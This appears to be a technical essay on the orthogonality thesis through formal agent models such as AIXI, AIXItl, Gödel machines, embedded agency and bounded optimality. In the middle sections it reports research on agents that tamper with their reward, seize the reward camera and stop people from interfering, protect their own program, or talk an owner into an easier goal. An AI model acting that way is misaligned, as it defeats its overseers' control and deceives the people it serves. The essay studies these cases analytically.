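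AIXI's admirers call it the most intelligent agent possible. They usually have in mind a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, the intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν), summing over all computable environments ν

Here V(π, ν) is π's expected reward in environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1, and w(ν) is a weight that is larger for simpler environments. No agent can score higher than AIXI if AIXI uses the same weights. Legg and Hutter acknowledge in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that the measure is a variant of an ordering from the theory of AIXI, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

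The measure scores an agent by the reward it gets, even if the agent wants something else. Leike and Hutter observe that the lowest possible score goes to AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that makes the same calculations to get as little reward as it can. Replacing every reward *r* with 1 − *r* turns one agent into the other, so getting the lowest score is as hard as getting the highest. If the reward in the two-program example is 1 for a 1 and 0 for a 0, the agent that values 1s scores 0.8 in a one-cycle life and the agent that values 0s scores 0.2, even though they are equally good at getting what they want.

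A share of the best attainable score was enough to compare the clip and tree agents. For utility functions in general, the worst attainable score matters too. If V(π) is now the average of u over the same weighted environments, then

competence = (V(π) − V(worst)) / (V(best) − V(worst))

Both agents now score 1, and each would score 0 on the other's goal. The formula subtracts the worst value because adding a constant to every utility never changes an agent's choices, so it shouldn't change the score either. Suppose the agent that values 1s also gets 100 points whatever it does. Without the subtraction, choosing R would give it 100.2 out of a possible 100.8, or more than 99%, although R is its worst option.

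### The charge of two intelligences

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis if intelligence means skill at reaching given goals. They object to its use in the larger argument that AI could destroy humanity because superintelligent AI would be beyond human control and might have any goal. In their view, the claim about control relies on a different notion, general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so a generally intelligent AI should be able to too. If the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, it is invalid.

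Müller and Cannon consider a chess computer that decides to seize the world's energy supplies, or kill everyone, to improve its results. A program that reasons only about the board would never come up with this. To become dangerous, it has to reason about its wider situation. Müller and Cannon ask why an AI that can do this would not also ask whether winning at chess is worth the trouble. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may choose to lose a battle to win the war.

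One possible reply uses AIXI, which considers every computable environment and every course of action open to it, so it isn't confined to the chessboard. But it never revises its objective, and Müller and Cannon themselves say that such systems leave no room for this. When AIXI looks at the wider situation, it predicts more consequences and compares more plans, but it scores them all by the same objective. The general's decision to give up the battle also serves a goal she already had, which is to win the war.

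They also list thoughts that defenders of the thesis would supposedly have to say a superhuman Go program can't have. One is that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery. But the program could know this and still have no preference for honour, like the cube maker that does very well on an ethics exam. Armstrong likewise defines a superhuman AI by its performance at almost every human task, from research to writing novels, and the definition doesn't require the AI to question its final goals.

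Müller and Cannon could insist that an agent isn't generally intelligent unless it can change its final goals for good reasons. The thesis would then be false of general intelligence by definition, but an agent that lacked this ability might still outwit everyone. Their objection is stronger when applied to physical machines. AIXI can consider everything because it has unlimited computing power, but a real AI has to judge what is relevant. Perhaps an AI that is good at this will also come to doubt its goals, a possibility that the formula for AIXI doesn't rule out.

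### Bad priors

AIXI's prior, the weights it gives programs before it has seen anything, depends on the choice of universal computer U, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. For pure prediction this choice matters little, because it changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no such guarantee.

For an agent with a fixed lifetime, they construct a universal computer that runs every environment with every possible scrambling of the agent's actions equally likely. This is like giving the two programs in the example weights of 0.5 each, so that L and R are equally likely to show a 1. The agent then expects the same result whatever it does, so every policy is optimal.

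Their other construction works for any computable policy, such as doing nothing. The agent assigns nearly all its probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows this policy and pays zero reward forever once it deviates. While the agent follows the policy, it never gets evidence against this belief, because it would see the same results whether or not the belief were true. It will deviate only if it expects almost no reward from following the policy. In a task that rewards correct guesses about a series of bits, AIXI could keep getting only a third of them right, while random guessing would get half.

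Such computers look contrived, but it is hard to say what is wrong with them. Requiring that ordinary programs run without much extra code would not rule out Leike and Hutter's computer. Ordinary programs need only about ten extra bits on it if the agent is to obey until its expected reward falls below one in a thousand. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more sceptical about the whole approach and rejects the appeal to simplicity that Legg and Hutter use to justify their weights.

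Another argument for AIXI was that it is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property, even a policy of doing nothing. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must act differently at some point. There is a computable environment that leads up to that point, then gives full reward forever to an agent that acts as the first policy does and none to any other. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't do at least as well as the first policy in every environment.

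AIXI is still optimal in the sense that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives. No agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, though AIXI doesn't get the most reward in every environment. Armstrong calls AIXI more successful at reaching its goals than any other agent, up to a finite constant. Given Leike and Hutter's results, this claim is safe only relative to a prior.

A bad prior can also hurt an agent with one goal more than an agent with another. An agent that wanted low rewards would want the threatened outcome of zero reward forever, so it would disobey at once, see that the rewards kept coming, and learn that the threat was false. An agent that wanted high rewards would keep obeying and never learn this. Judged by a more sensible prior, the two agents could differ greatly in competence, even though they started with the same formula and the same beliefs.

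The thesis still holds because each goal can have its own agent, with a prior that doesn't severely impair it. Leike and Hutter's results give no reason to think that it would be harder to give a sensible prior to an agent that wants paperclips than to any other agent. An agent can also sometimes overcome a bad prior by exploring, though Leike and Hutter warn that the exploring agents known to do this take actions that they expect to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

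### Every behaviour maximizes something

Leike and Hutter also prove that any behaviour is optimal under some prior for an agent with a finite life. Any behaviour is likewise optimal under some utility function. Given any policy, let u be 1 for histories in which every action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 for all others. The policy then scores 1, the maximum. By this standard, even a stone is optimal for a utility function that rewards lying still. Since every behaviour is optimal for some goal, showing that optimal agents can have many different goals establishes little.

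Requiring a goal to concern what the agent observes rather than what it does doesn't help much. In the two-cycle example, an agent that always chooses L isn't optimal for the goal of showing 1s. But it sees the same digit twice whichever program is running, so it is optimal for the goal of seeing matching digits.

Both cases depend on choosing the goal after looking at the behaviour, whereas the orthogonality thesis starts with the goal. If the goal is to show 1s, always choosing L averages 1.6, while the best policy averages 1.8 and the worst 0.2. Its competence is therefore (1.6 − 0.2)/(1.8 − 0.2), or 87.5%. The prior must also be fixed beforehand, or someone could pick one that makes the agent's behaviour look highly competent.

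Even a goal named in advance may be too easy to reveal anything about an agent's intelligence. A stone can lie perfectly still, and a superintelligence with that goal would never need to use its intelligence. The thesis is interesting because it also covers goals that a fixed routine would fail to achieve in most environments. For example, a machine that repeats the same arm movements can make paperclips only while someone keeps putting the wire in the same place.

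## What the mathematics leaves out: goals about the world and agents inside it

AIXI's formula can take almost any utility function, but the resulting agent differs from a real paperclip maximizer. Its objective depends only on what it does and observes, so paperclips it can't see don't count. It acts from outside its environment, so nothing there can damage it, and it can't rewrite its own program.

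Such an omission counts against the orthogonality thesis only if it is harder to repair for some goals than for others. For example, if nobody could design an agent that understood it could be smashed, agents with goals about clips and agents with goals about trees would be equally unaware of the danger.

### Agents that seize their reward

An agent that maximizes reward might take over whatever device supplies it. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models this with a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. Along with each ordinary action, the agent sends the box a program, which alters the next observation before the agent receives it.

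A reward maximizer would program the box to report the highest reward, 1, in every cycle. Suppose the agent thinks the box exists with probability P, and expects to earn an average reward of r by honest work. Using the box is worth at least P. Honest work is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), if we generously assume that it would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

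P > 1/(2 − r)

The agent has to be more than two thirds sure that the box exists if honest work earns 0.5, and about 91% sure if honest work earns 0.9. It can become surer by exploring.

Ring and Orseau consider three other agents. The first has the goal of seeing certain observations, and it uses the box to see them sooner. The second has the goal of predicting its observations correctly, so it uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. The third seeks knowledge. It learns most when something surprises it, and a program it wrote itself can't keep surprising it, so it has no reason to use the box all the time. Ring and Orseau conclude that only the knowledge seeker behaves as its designers intended, though their arguments are mostly informal.

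The other agents don't fail at their own objectives, so this isn't evidence that curiosity is a better goal for an intelligent agent than clips. A reward maximizer that receives 1 in every cycle is doing as well as any agent could. The designer, who wanted clips, failed by using reward as a substitute. To get an agent that wants clips, we need an objective that the agent can't satisfy by changing what it sees.

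Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an ordinary camera could serve as the delusion box. They imagine a magic box that displays a number for how good the world is, which the agent receives as reward through a camera. The agent's experience is consistent with reward depending on the number on the box or on the number the camera records. The agent can test which is right by holding paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. Once it learns that the reward follows the paper, it has a reason to control the camera and to stop people from interfering.

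The argument assumes that the agent can think of hypotheses at least as well as people can, that it plans rationally when it is uncertain, and that it has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended. The agent must also lose little by running the test. Some plan must give it control of its reward, and it must be able to defeat people who try to stop it. A designer could try to make one of these assumptions false, for example by building in that bias towards the intended hypothesis.

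Another objection is that an agent trained with rewards may not plan to get them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. The argument of Cohen and his co-authors therefore applies most clearly to agents like AIXI, which maximize reward by definition. It also applies equally whether the number on the box measures clips, trees or human happiness.

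### Two repairs

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, replaces the reward with uncertainty about the right utility function. His agent starts with a set of candidate utility functions and changes their probabilities as it learns. The value of an action *a* is

Σ P(*h* | *a*) × Σ P(U | *h*) × U(*h*)

The first sum covers every possible complete history *h*, and the second covers every candidate U. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich. The right utility function depends on whether the customer is at home or at work, so the drone should change its utility function when it learns where she is.

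Such an agent may try to influence what it learns. Suppose its owner is equally likely to ask it to make clips or plant trees, and it could score 30 on the first task but only 10 on the second. It expects to score 20 if it waits for her decision, but 30 if it can talk her into asking for clips. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when some kinds of agent have this problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

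This problem does favor some goals over others, because the agent prefers to learn whichever goal is easiest to score highly on. It affects which goal the agent ends up with, but not how well the agent could pursue the other one. If the designers give one utility function a probability of 1 from the start, the agent has no learning process to manipulate.

Bill Hibbard's repair, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, keeps a single utility function but applies it to the agent's model of the world. The agent first finds the model *q* that best explains its history *h*. It then calculates

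u(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × u(*h*, *z*), summing over *z*

where *z* is a possible history of the model's internal states. These states can include things that the agent never observes.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent tries to predict a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new position at random. An agent that watches the switch predicts it correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, or 87.5% overall. The agent could instead overwrite its observations, but then it would lose track of the switch and be right only half the time, so it keeps watching. In another example, the agent has to match a switch it never sees, and it works out the position from two other switches. It still has no reason to tamper with its observations, because that would leave it with less information.

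These utility functions don't reward accurate observation itself, so the agent values it only because it helps with the goal, as the clip agent values better tools. Hibbard admits that two examples don't prove that every agent of this kind would behave well. He also notes that an agent with an accurate model of a completely predictable world would have no reason to keep observing it. That is harmless in principle, since such an agent would know the position of the switch without looking.

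The repair requires a good model. In a separate note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. Such a mistake would be as bad for an agent that wanted trees as for one that wanted clips.

### Finding the diamonds

Hibbard's agent needs a utility function before it has learned its model. The designer therefore has to describe the thing that matters and hope the description will later match something in the model. This is easy in chess, because the designer knows the whole environment. In the physical world, the designer might use text, pictures or measurements to identify a person called John Smith and his health. Hibbard thinks a utility function of this kind is impossible if the designer knows nothing about the environment.

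The description may match nothing in the model, or several things. One commenter on Arbital asked whether an agent could maximize phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning released. A designer who believed in phlogiston could write the goal down, but an agent that understood oxygen would find nothing that the word referred to. Hibbard says that such an agent may fail, or may keep searching for a match. If everyone agrees that phlogiston doesn't exist, though, this is no worse than failing at an impossible goal. Trouble matching the description of diamonds would be more serious, because diamonds exist.

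Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) deals with agents that replace their models. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model. A utility function that refers to the old model's states may have no definite meaning in the new one. De Blanc suggests looking for a translation between the two models that makes them behave as similarly as possible, and using it to carry the old utilities over to the new model.

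For instance, suppose an agent's first model has "diamond" and "glass" as basic materials, worth 1 and 0, and its next model has only atoms and bonds. A new synthetic crystal might behave mostly like the first model's diamond and partly like its glass. A translation between the models could treat the crystal as diamond with probability 0.7 and as glass with probability 0.3, which would make it worth 0.7. This gives the agent a definite goal again, but a jeweller and a drill maker might have wanted different values for the crystal. Both goals are possible, and someone who says only that the agent should want diamonds hasn't chosen between them.

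Models can also differ about diamonds when no observation could show which is right. Suppose two programs predict the same observations, but one includes diamonds in a sealed vault and the other leaves the vault empty. If the first program is ten bits longer, AIXI's prior makes it 1,024 times less probable. An agent that used these programs to count diamonds would be almost certain that the vault was empty. This would not matter to an agent that cared only about its observations, because both programs predict the same ones. The same difficulty can arise when an agent has to use a simplified model, because it will keep models that predict its observations well, and these may not be good at counting diamonds.

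An agent can keep a goal about sensory data however much its theories change, because the goal refers to a fixed input channel. A goal about the world is harder to keep, because the agent has to carry it over to each new theory. Arbital concedes that it would be hard to adapt AIXI to the goal of creating massive diamonds.

With unlimited computing, an agent that cares about diamonds is possible in theory. Its utility function could assign a number of diamonds to every history of every program that might be running the environment. The agent would never have to translate its goal into the terms of a new theory, because the function already covers any theory it might adopt. No person could write out such a function, but the in-principle claim doesn't require that. The same construction works for clips and trees.

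The mathematics leaves open whether an efficient agent would do as well with goals about the world as with goals about its sensory data. In the comments on Arbital's entry, Christiano suggests that optimizing for sensory data may be a core part of some useful algorithms. An agent might then have to spend a constant fraction of its resources redirecting them towards any other goal. If the fraction were a tenth, an agent with a goal about the world would pass a test that required 50% efficiency but fail Yudkowsky's 95% test and Christiano's stricter one.

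Arbital also reports that Christiano gives some significant probability to a stronger possibility, that only some goals can remain stable in powerful AIs. When an AI retrains parts of itself, people or other programs might be able to properly supervise only direct functions of sense data. This would make the thesis false for many goals, but it wouldn't make AIs kind, because human welfare is also a goal about the world and is much harder to describe than paperclips.

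### An agent made of the same stuff as its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts an agent like AIXI with one that is part of the world it is trying to change. AIXI is like someone playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can alter the player's brain. The world can alter an embedded agent. The agent is also smaller than the world, so it can't model the world completely, and it is made of parts that it could damage or improve.

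A robot that ran AIXI's formula might let a rock fall on its own computer, because none of its hypotheses includes the possibility that a rock could destroy its program. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that reward maximizers of this type may never become superintelligent, since an agent that doesn't model itself can't protect or improve its hardware. Goals with short deadlines would suffer less, whatever their content. An agent that only had to make a paperclip or plant a tree in the next minute would probably finish before anything hit it.

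A more technical problem arises when two such agents meet. AIXI considers only computable environments but isn't computable itself, so its hypotheses don't include an environment that contains another AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a repair that uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the device. It may answer at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. An AIXI that considers programs with access to such an oracle can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but the agent still has unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how it would treat repeated self-improvement.

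Wyeth and Hutter also study a more direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as free choices and predicts only what follows from them. Joint AIXI predicts its actions and observations together, as parts of one sequence that a single program might produce. They test this on an environment that returns the agent's last action as its next observation. The rule is simple, but they prove that for some sequence of actions the agent never becomes reliably confident of it.

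The trouble arises because some of the programs the agent considers stop producing output, so the probabilities it assigns to the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Nobody knows whether this also works for environments with an element of chance.

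These proofs don't use rewards. The agent's goal could still matter indirectly, because it affects which actions the agent takes. A clip agent might choose one of the bad sequences when a tree agent wouldn't. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. Even if it did, an agent that uses the rescaled probabilities could still have either goal.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop a general theory of agents that predict their own behavior. Each agent considers possible universes that include itself, its surroundings and any other agents, and assigns higher prior probability to simpler universes. Reflective oracles let the agents predict one another consistently, even though each agent's predictions must account for the other agents' predictions.

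An agent that models itself in this way can act differently. Suppose two identical agents each care only about the clips in their own warehouse, and each can share its tools or keep them. If both share, each makes 3 clips, and if neither does, each makes 1. If only one shares, it makes none and the other makes 5. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the other's will keep its tools, because that gives it more clips whatever the other does. But Meulemans and colleagues' agents treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Each expects its twin to match its choice, so it compares 3 clips with 1 and shares.

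The calculation would be the same for trees. Each agent shares to get more of what it wants, not out of generosity. An agent with an unusual goal might find fewer agents similar enough to cooperate with in this way, which could put it at a disadvantage. But which goals are unusual would depend on which other agents existed, and in a world full of clip agents, wanting human welfare would be the unusual goal.

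### Does self-reference break the thesis?

*Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, a 2023 post, argues that embedded agents cannot have just any goal. It starts from Armstrong's exception for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. A powerful agent that wants to change the physical world is an important part of that world, so its model of the world must include the agent itself. The post concludes that every goal about the physical world falls under the exception.

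This reads Armstrong's exception too broadly. A goal of making clips doesn't refer to the agent, even though the agent's intelligence affects how many clips there are. The number of trees in a forest depends on the rainfall, but a goal of having more trees is not about rain. Making clips also usually requires the agent to stay intelligent, whereas the exception covers goals such as becoming less efficient.

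The post's other argument is that parts of the agent could conflict. The world model is built to predict accurately, while the search for plans is built to achieve the goal. The search could interfere with the model to make success look certain, and the post says the designer must add "don't break the world model" to the agent's values to prevent this. The model could also give the search false information, so that the agent acts in ways that make the model's predictions come true.

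Several people replied that no such addition was necessary. One pointed out that an agent that wants to do something difficult already has a reason to want a better model of whatever affects the task. Hibbard's agents support this reply, since they refuse to tamper with their observations even though their utility functions don't mention those observations. The post is right about agents whose utility comes straight from their observations, as the delusion box shows, but other kinds of agent are possible.

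A stranger idea is that the model might deceive the search. One reply compared this to an agent that wants to go left, where the clips are, until its own world model invents a horde of zombies to scare it to the right. To do this, the model would need a second, accurate model of the world and its own way of choosing actions, which would make it a complete agent. Ring and Orseau's prediction seeker shows that an agent rewarded for good predictions may make its observations more predictable. But a designer can instead choose the model by how well it explains past observations, as Hibbard does, so changing the future gives the model no advantage.

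### Successors that an agent can trust

The simplest formulas for AIXI-like agents also leave out self-modification. A critic could therefore accept everything so far and still hold that agents able to rewrite themselves all end up with the same goal. If such agents were also much more powerful than others, only that goal would be compatible with the highest levels of intelligence.

Against this, Hibbard proves a formal version of the argument from Gandhi's pill. His agent chooses its next action together with the policy it will follow afterwards, which may have a different utility function. It judges every option by its present utility function. If its current policy is already the best by that standard, the agent can't gain by switching to another, so it never changes its goal. This holds for any utility function, whether or not that function uses a model of the world.

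The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a definite improvement, and that the environment can't read or alter its program. Ring and Orseau drop the second assumption, which makes the program's survival important. A reward maximizer with a delusion box can get the highest reward for as long as its program remains intact. In a simplified case, they argue, its best behavior is exactly the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its program. The two agents still have different final goals, and would behave differently if someone took the box away.

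Hibbard's agent can calculate the value of every possible successor, but a real agent that wanted to build something smarter than itself couldn't predict everything its successor would do. It would need some general reason to trust the successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff address this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent approves the construction of successors much like itself, so that the same kind of agent can repeat indefinitely, like tiles on a floor.

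Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action will achieve its goal G. T is a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. The agent is considering building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system.

1. The agent knows that its successor will take an action only if T proves that the action achieves G.
2. To approve the successor, the agent has to conclude that these actions really will achieve G.
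3. It therefore needs to prove, in T, that if T proves such a statement, the statement is true.
4. Löb's theorem says that T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when T can already prove S itself.

The agent can therefore approve its successor's action only if it could have proved the action was good without relying on the successor's proof. This removes much of the benefit of building a successor that can find new proofs.

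T can't prove that everything it proves is true, as the statement 0 = 1 shows. If T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", Löb's theorem would imply that T proves 0 = 1. A sound T can't prove a false statement, so it can't prove even this one conditional about its own reliability.

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker system. An agent that uses a strong system T₃ may be able to prove that everything provable in a weaker system T₂ is true. It can then trust a successor that uses T₂. That successor can trust one that uses T₁, which can trust one that uses T₀. Each generation can prove less than the one before, and the process has to stop after three generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explore ways to avoid this decline but regard them as partial solutions.

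The four steps don't depend on what G is. The agent has the same difficulty trusting a successor that will make clips as one that will protect human beings, as long as T can express both goals. A goal that mentioned proofs, such as never relying on a system as strong as one's own, would be an exception, but it specifies how the agent must reason, and Arbital already excludes goals of that type.

Arbital says that by early 2017 researchers had described agents that can reason about themselves, keep their goals, and assign probabilities to mathematical statements they haven't proved, though these agents would need enormous computing power. It adds that every one of these designs works with any choice of utility function. This weakens the suggestion that self-reflection by itself leads to a particular goal, because one would then expect designs that include reflection to restrict the choice.

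Christiano's doubts concern agents with less computing power and many internal parts. He suggests that some of an agent's internal processes might become good at spreading themselves instead of serving its overall goal. An agent that wanted paperclips would have to keep suppressing these processes, while one that only wanted to expand its own influence might suppress them less and let its character drift. The formal designs don't describe competition between an agent's parts, so they can't settle whether this would happen. Christiano offers it as one of several ways in which the thesis might fail, and he doesn't estimate how much of a burden the suppression would be. Some suppression may be necessary for any competent behavior, in which case the agent that wanted influence would have to do most of it too.

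## From unlimited computing to a physical machine

AIXI accepts almost any objective, but no computer can run it. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves this for every choice of universal computer. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, an environment could run the same program to predict AIXI's next action and reward only agents that did something else. That environment would be computable, so AIXI should be able to cope with it, which is a contradiction. A computable policy can come close to AIXI, but the only proof so far relies on a table that nobody knows how to fill in, and the in-principle claim needs an actual procedure.

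### AIXItl

Hutter gives a version of AIXI with limited computing, called AIXItl, where *t* limits computing time and *l* limits program length. He first tries keeping AIXI's formula but considering only environments that are short and quick to compute. This agent still searches every sequence of moves by brute force. In chess, it would be guaranteed to beat only brute-force players with far less time, which play badly. Hutter therefore has AIXItl search through programs that choose actions instead of programs that predict the world.

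In every cycle, each candidate program must propose an action and estimate how much future reward it will earn. A program could be selected just because its estimate is too high, so Hutter admits only programs with a proof that they never overestimate their reward.

1. Write out every string of bits up to a chosen proof length, and keep the strings that prove that some program never overrates itself.
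2. Discard any of those programs longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far. If one takes more than *t* steps, stop it and set its claim to zero.
4. Take the action suggested by the program with the highest claim.
5. Receive the next observation and reward, and return to step 3.

Hutter proves that AIXItl's claims are always at least as high as those of any program that meets the three limits on time, length and proof. The computation time per cycle is of order *t* × 2^*l*. For programs of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, 2^*l* is about 10^301. A computer that could run 10^30 candidates every second would need about 10^271 seconds to choose one action, and the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Checking the proofs beforehand typically takes even longer, because the proofs are longer than the programs. Hutter thinks a direct implementation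 is possible for toy environments at best.

AIXItl nevertheless supports the in-principle claim with a definite procedure for any goal that a designer can express as reward. One small restriction is that rewards can never be negative, because otherwise a claim of zero might not be a safe underestimate. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) describes this as easy to amend. Adding a constant to every reward would remove the restriction, though it can change how the agent values histories that stop.

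AIXItl may serve some goals better than others, even though the formula for its computing time doesn't mention the objective, because the objective determines what the proofs have to show. Suppose one program makes clips at once and can prove that it will earn 20, while another improves its tools first and will earn 30, but can prove only 15 within the length limit. AIXItl picks the first. If the matching proof for trees were short enough to fit within the limit, an AIXItl with the goal of making trees would improve its tools and earn 30, using the same algorithm and the same amount of computing.

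### The Gödel machine

AIXItl never improves its own procedure, and in every cycle it runs all the programs that passed the initial proof check. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that can replace any part of its own program, including the part that looks for improvements. It starts with an ordinary, possibly mediocre problem solver and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial program, whatever its designers know about the environment, and its utility function, which takes the cost of computing into account. The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, rather than listing proofs in order of length, because some long proofs have a simple pattern that a short program can generate.

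Before it changes itself, the machine has to prove that switching to the new code now would yield more utility than keeping its current code, which would continue to search for other rewrites. Suppose the machine makes 10 clips an hour and has 100 hours left. It finds a rewrite that would make 12 an hour but would erase the searcher. The rewrite would yield 1,200 clips, compared with 1,000 if nothing ever changed. But if the present searcher would find a way to make 20 an hour after another 10 hours, keeping the current code would yield 100 + 1,800 = 1,900 clips. The first rewrite is then the worse choice, so the machine can't prove that it's better and keeps searching. This is why Schmidhuber calls the machine's changes globally optimal, relative to its axioms and its initial searcher.

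This requirement is hard to meet because the machine has to prove something about what its own search would otherwise find. Until it succeeds, it keeps using its original problem solver. If a rewrite installs a new searcher, the machine may also meet the obstacle from Löb's theorem, since it has to rely on proofs it hasn't seen. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by improvements that nobody can prove, because he thinks humans couldn't do much about them either. But engineers often adopt a change without proof because it did well in tests, and a Gödel machine that required a proof could fall behind them.

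To make trees the machine's goal, its designer would replace the axioms that define utility. Schmidhuber concedes that for some pathological combinations of environment and utility function, the machine can never prove that any rewrite is worthwhile. It would then be no better at those goals than its first program. This limitation applies to one design, and the thesis allows a different design for each goal.

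### A designer without limits

Armstrong cites AIXItl and Gödel machines as agents that work with any reward signal, but admits that they need enormous amounts of computing. To extend the argument to physical agents, he imagines an agent like AIXI, with goal G and unlimited resources, whose task is to design and train an AI that could exist in our universe and would achieve G there. The designer would produce the most effective design possible, which would be a highly intelligent physical agent with goal G. In his argument, it doesn't matter that the designer itself could never exist.

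Armstrong is right that a design can work whether or not its designer exists. But the designer can only choose among possible designs. If someone asked it for the best paper bridge across the Atlantic, it would deliver the best one possible, and nobody could cross it. Armstrong says the AI can exist "if the super-agent can succeed", but anyone who doubts that a competent physical agent could have goal G will also doubt that the designer would succeed.

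The designer may also know too much. If it could work out the whole future of our world, its best design for making clips might be a machine that follows a fixed list of movements, beginning with a walk to a particular seam of iron ore. This machine would make many clips in our world but would be useless in any other. Armstrong defines an AI as something that achieves goals in varied and general situations, so the machine wouldn't count as one. To get an intelligent agent, the designer has to prepare it for many possible worlds without knowing which one it will face.

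### What a denier has to accept

Armstrong lists seven things that anyone who denies the thesis must believe about some goal G. He says the other six derive from the first.

| Claim about G | Does it follow from the first? |
|---|---|
| 1. No efficient real-world algorithm can have goal G | It is the denial itself |
| 2. A being with goal G and unlimited resources would fail to design one | Yes |
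| 3. A motivated human society would fail to design one in a million years | Yes |
| 4. A rich and motivated human society could not achieve G itself | No |
| 5. Neither could any alien society | No |
| 6. No reinforcement learning could train one | Yes |
| 7. No evolutionary pressure could produce one | Yes |

Claims 2, 3, 6 and 7 each deny that a particular method could produce the algorithm. A denier who has accepted the first claim must accept these too, because nothing can produce an algorithm that can't exist. If the algorithm did exist, the unlimited designer would find it, but a society, a training method or evolution might miss it. Someone could therefore accept claims 3, 6 and 7 and still believe the thesis.

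Claim 4 doesn't follow, and Armstrong thinks it contradicts what we know about human nature more clearly than the other claims do. Someone who denies the thesis can hold that no efficient mind could want paperclips for their own sake and still agree that people would make them for money. Armstrong could reply that, on his informal definition, a society that reliably brings about G has G as a goal. But the first claim is about efficient algorithms, and a society might achieve G very wastefully.

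The example of a society is more useful as a separate argument for the weak form. A society paid to pursue G is a physical system that steers the world towards G about as capably as a human civilization could. This supports the weak form for a wide range of goals, at least for readers who accept Armstrong's definition of having a goal. It doesn't cover efficiency or agents much more capable than a civilization.

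### The best program for a given machine

Armstrong's designer has to find the best agent that fits in our world. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define such an agent without imagining a designer. They begin with a complaint about the usual standard of rationality. A chess program may be certain to choose the right move and take 10^50 times too long to do it. They propose to judge whole programs instead of single decisions, and to judge them by what happens when a particular machine runs them. For a machine M and a utility function U, the bounded-optimal program is the program *l*, among all those that M can run, with the largest value of

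Σ p(E) × V(*l*, M, E), summing over environments E

Here p(E) is the probability of environment E, and V is the utility, measured by U, of everything that happens when M runs *l* in E. If the program is still computing when its time runs out, V includes the resulting loss. Because the sum covers many environments, a list of movements that works in only one of them will usually score badly.

A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many different programs. Russell and Subramanian work this out for chess on a computer with eight megabytes, which could hold any one of 2^(2^26) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Any finite list of scores has a highest one, so for every goal G and every physical machine, there is a best program for G. This establishes part of Armstrong's step from unlimited computing to a physical machine.

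The best program for a machine is hard to find. Russell and Subramanian identify best programs only for very simple agents, which run a fixed series of decision procedures and act on the best result so far. In their simulation of a machine that sorts letters by reading postcodes, the best series of neural networks does about 7% better than the best single network at the most favourable speed. They have not identified the best chess program for the eight-megabyte computer.

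The best program may also be poor. Suppose a machine must act within five seconds and has three procedures for making clips, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The best program is the best procedure that finishes in time, so the clip agent gets 0.5. Suppose also that the procedures for planting trees give results worth the same amounts but take twice as long. Only the first finishes, so the tree agent gets 0.2. Either agent could get 0.7 with unlimited time, so on this machine the best clip program achieves 71% of that value and the best tree program 29%. The weak form could be true of both goals, but this result can't establish the strong form, because the existence of a best program for each goal doesn't show that the two programs are equally competent.

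The tree agent doesn't necessarily refute the strong form. Good planting may take more computation whatever the agent's final goal, and the strong form allows for difficulty inherent in the task. A counterexample would be a program with some other final goal that, when paid to plant trees on the same machine, planted more than any program with trees as its final goal.

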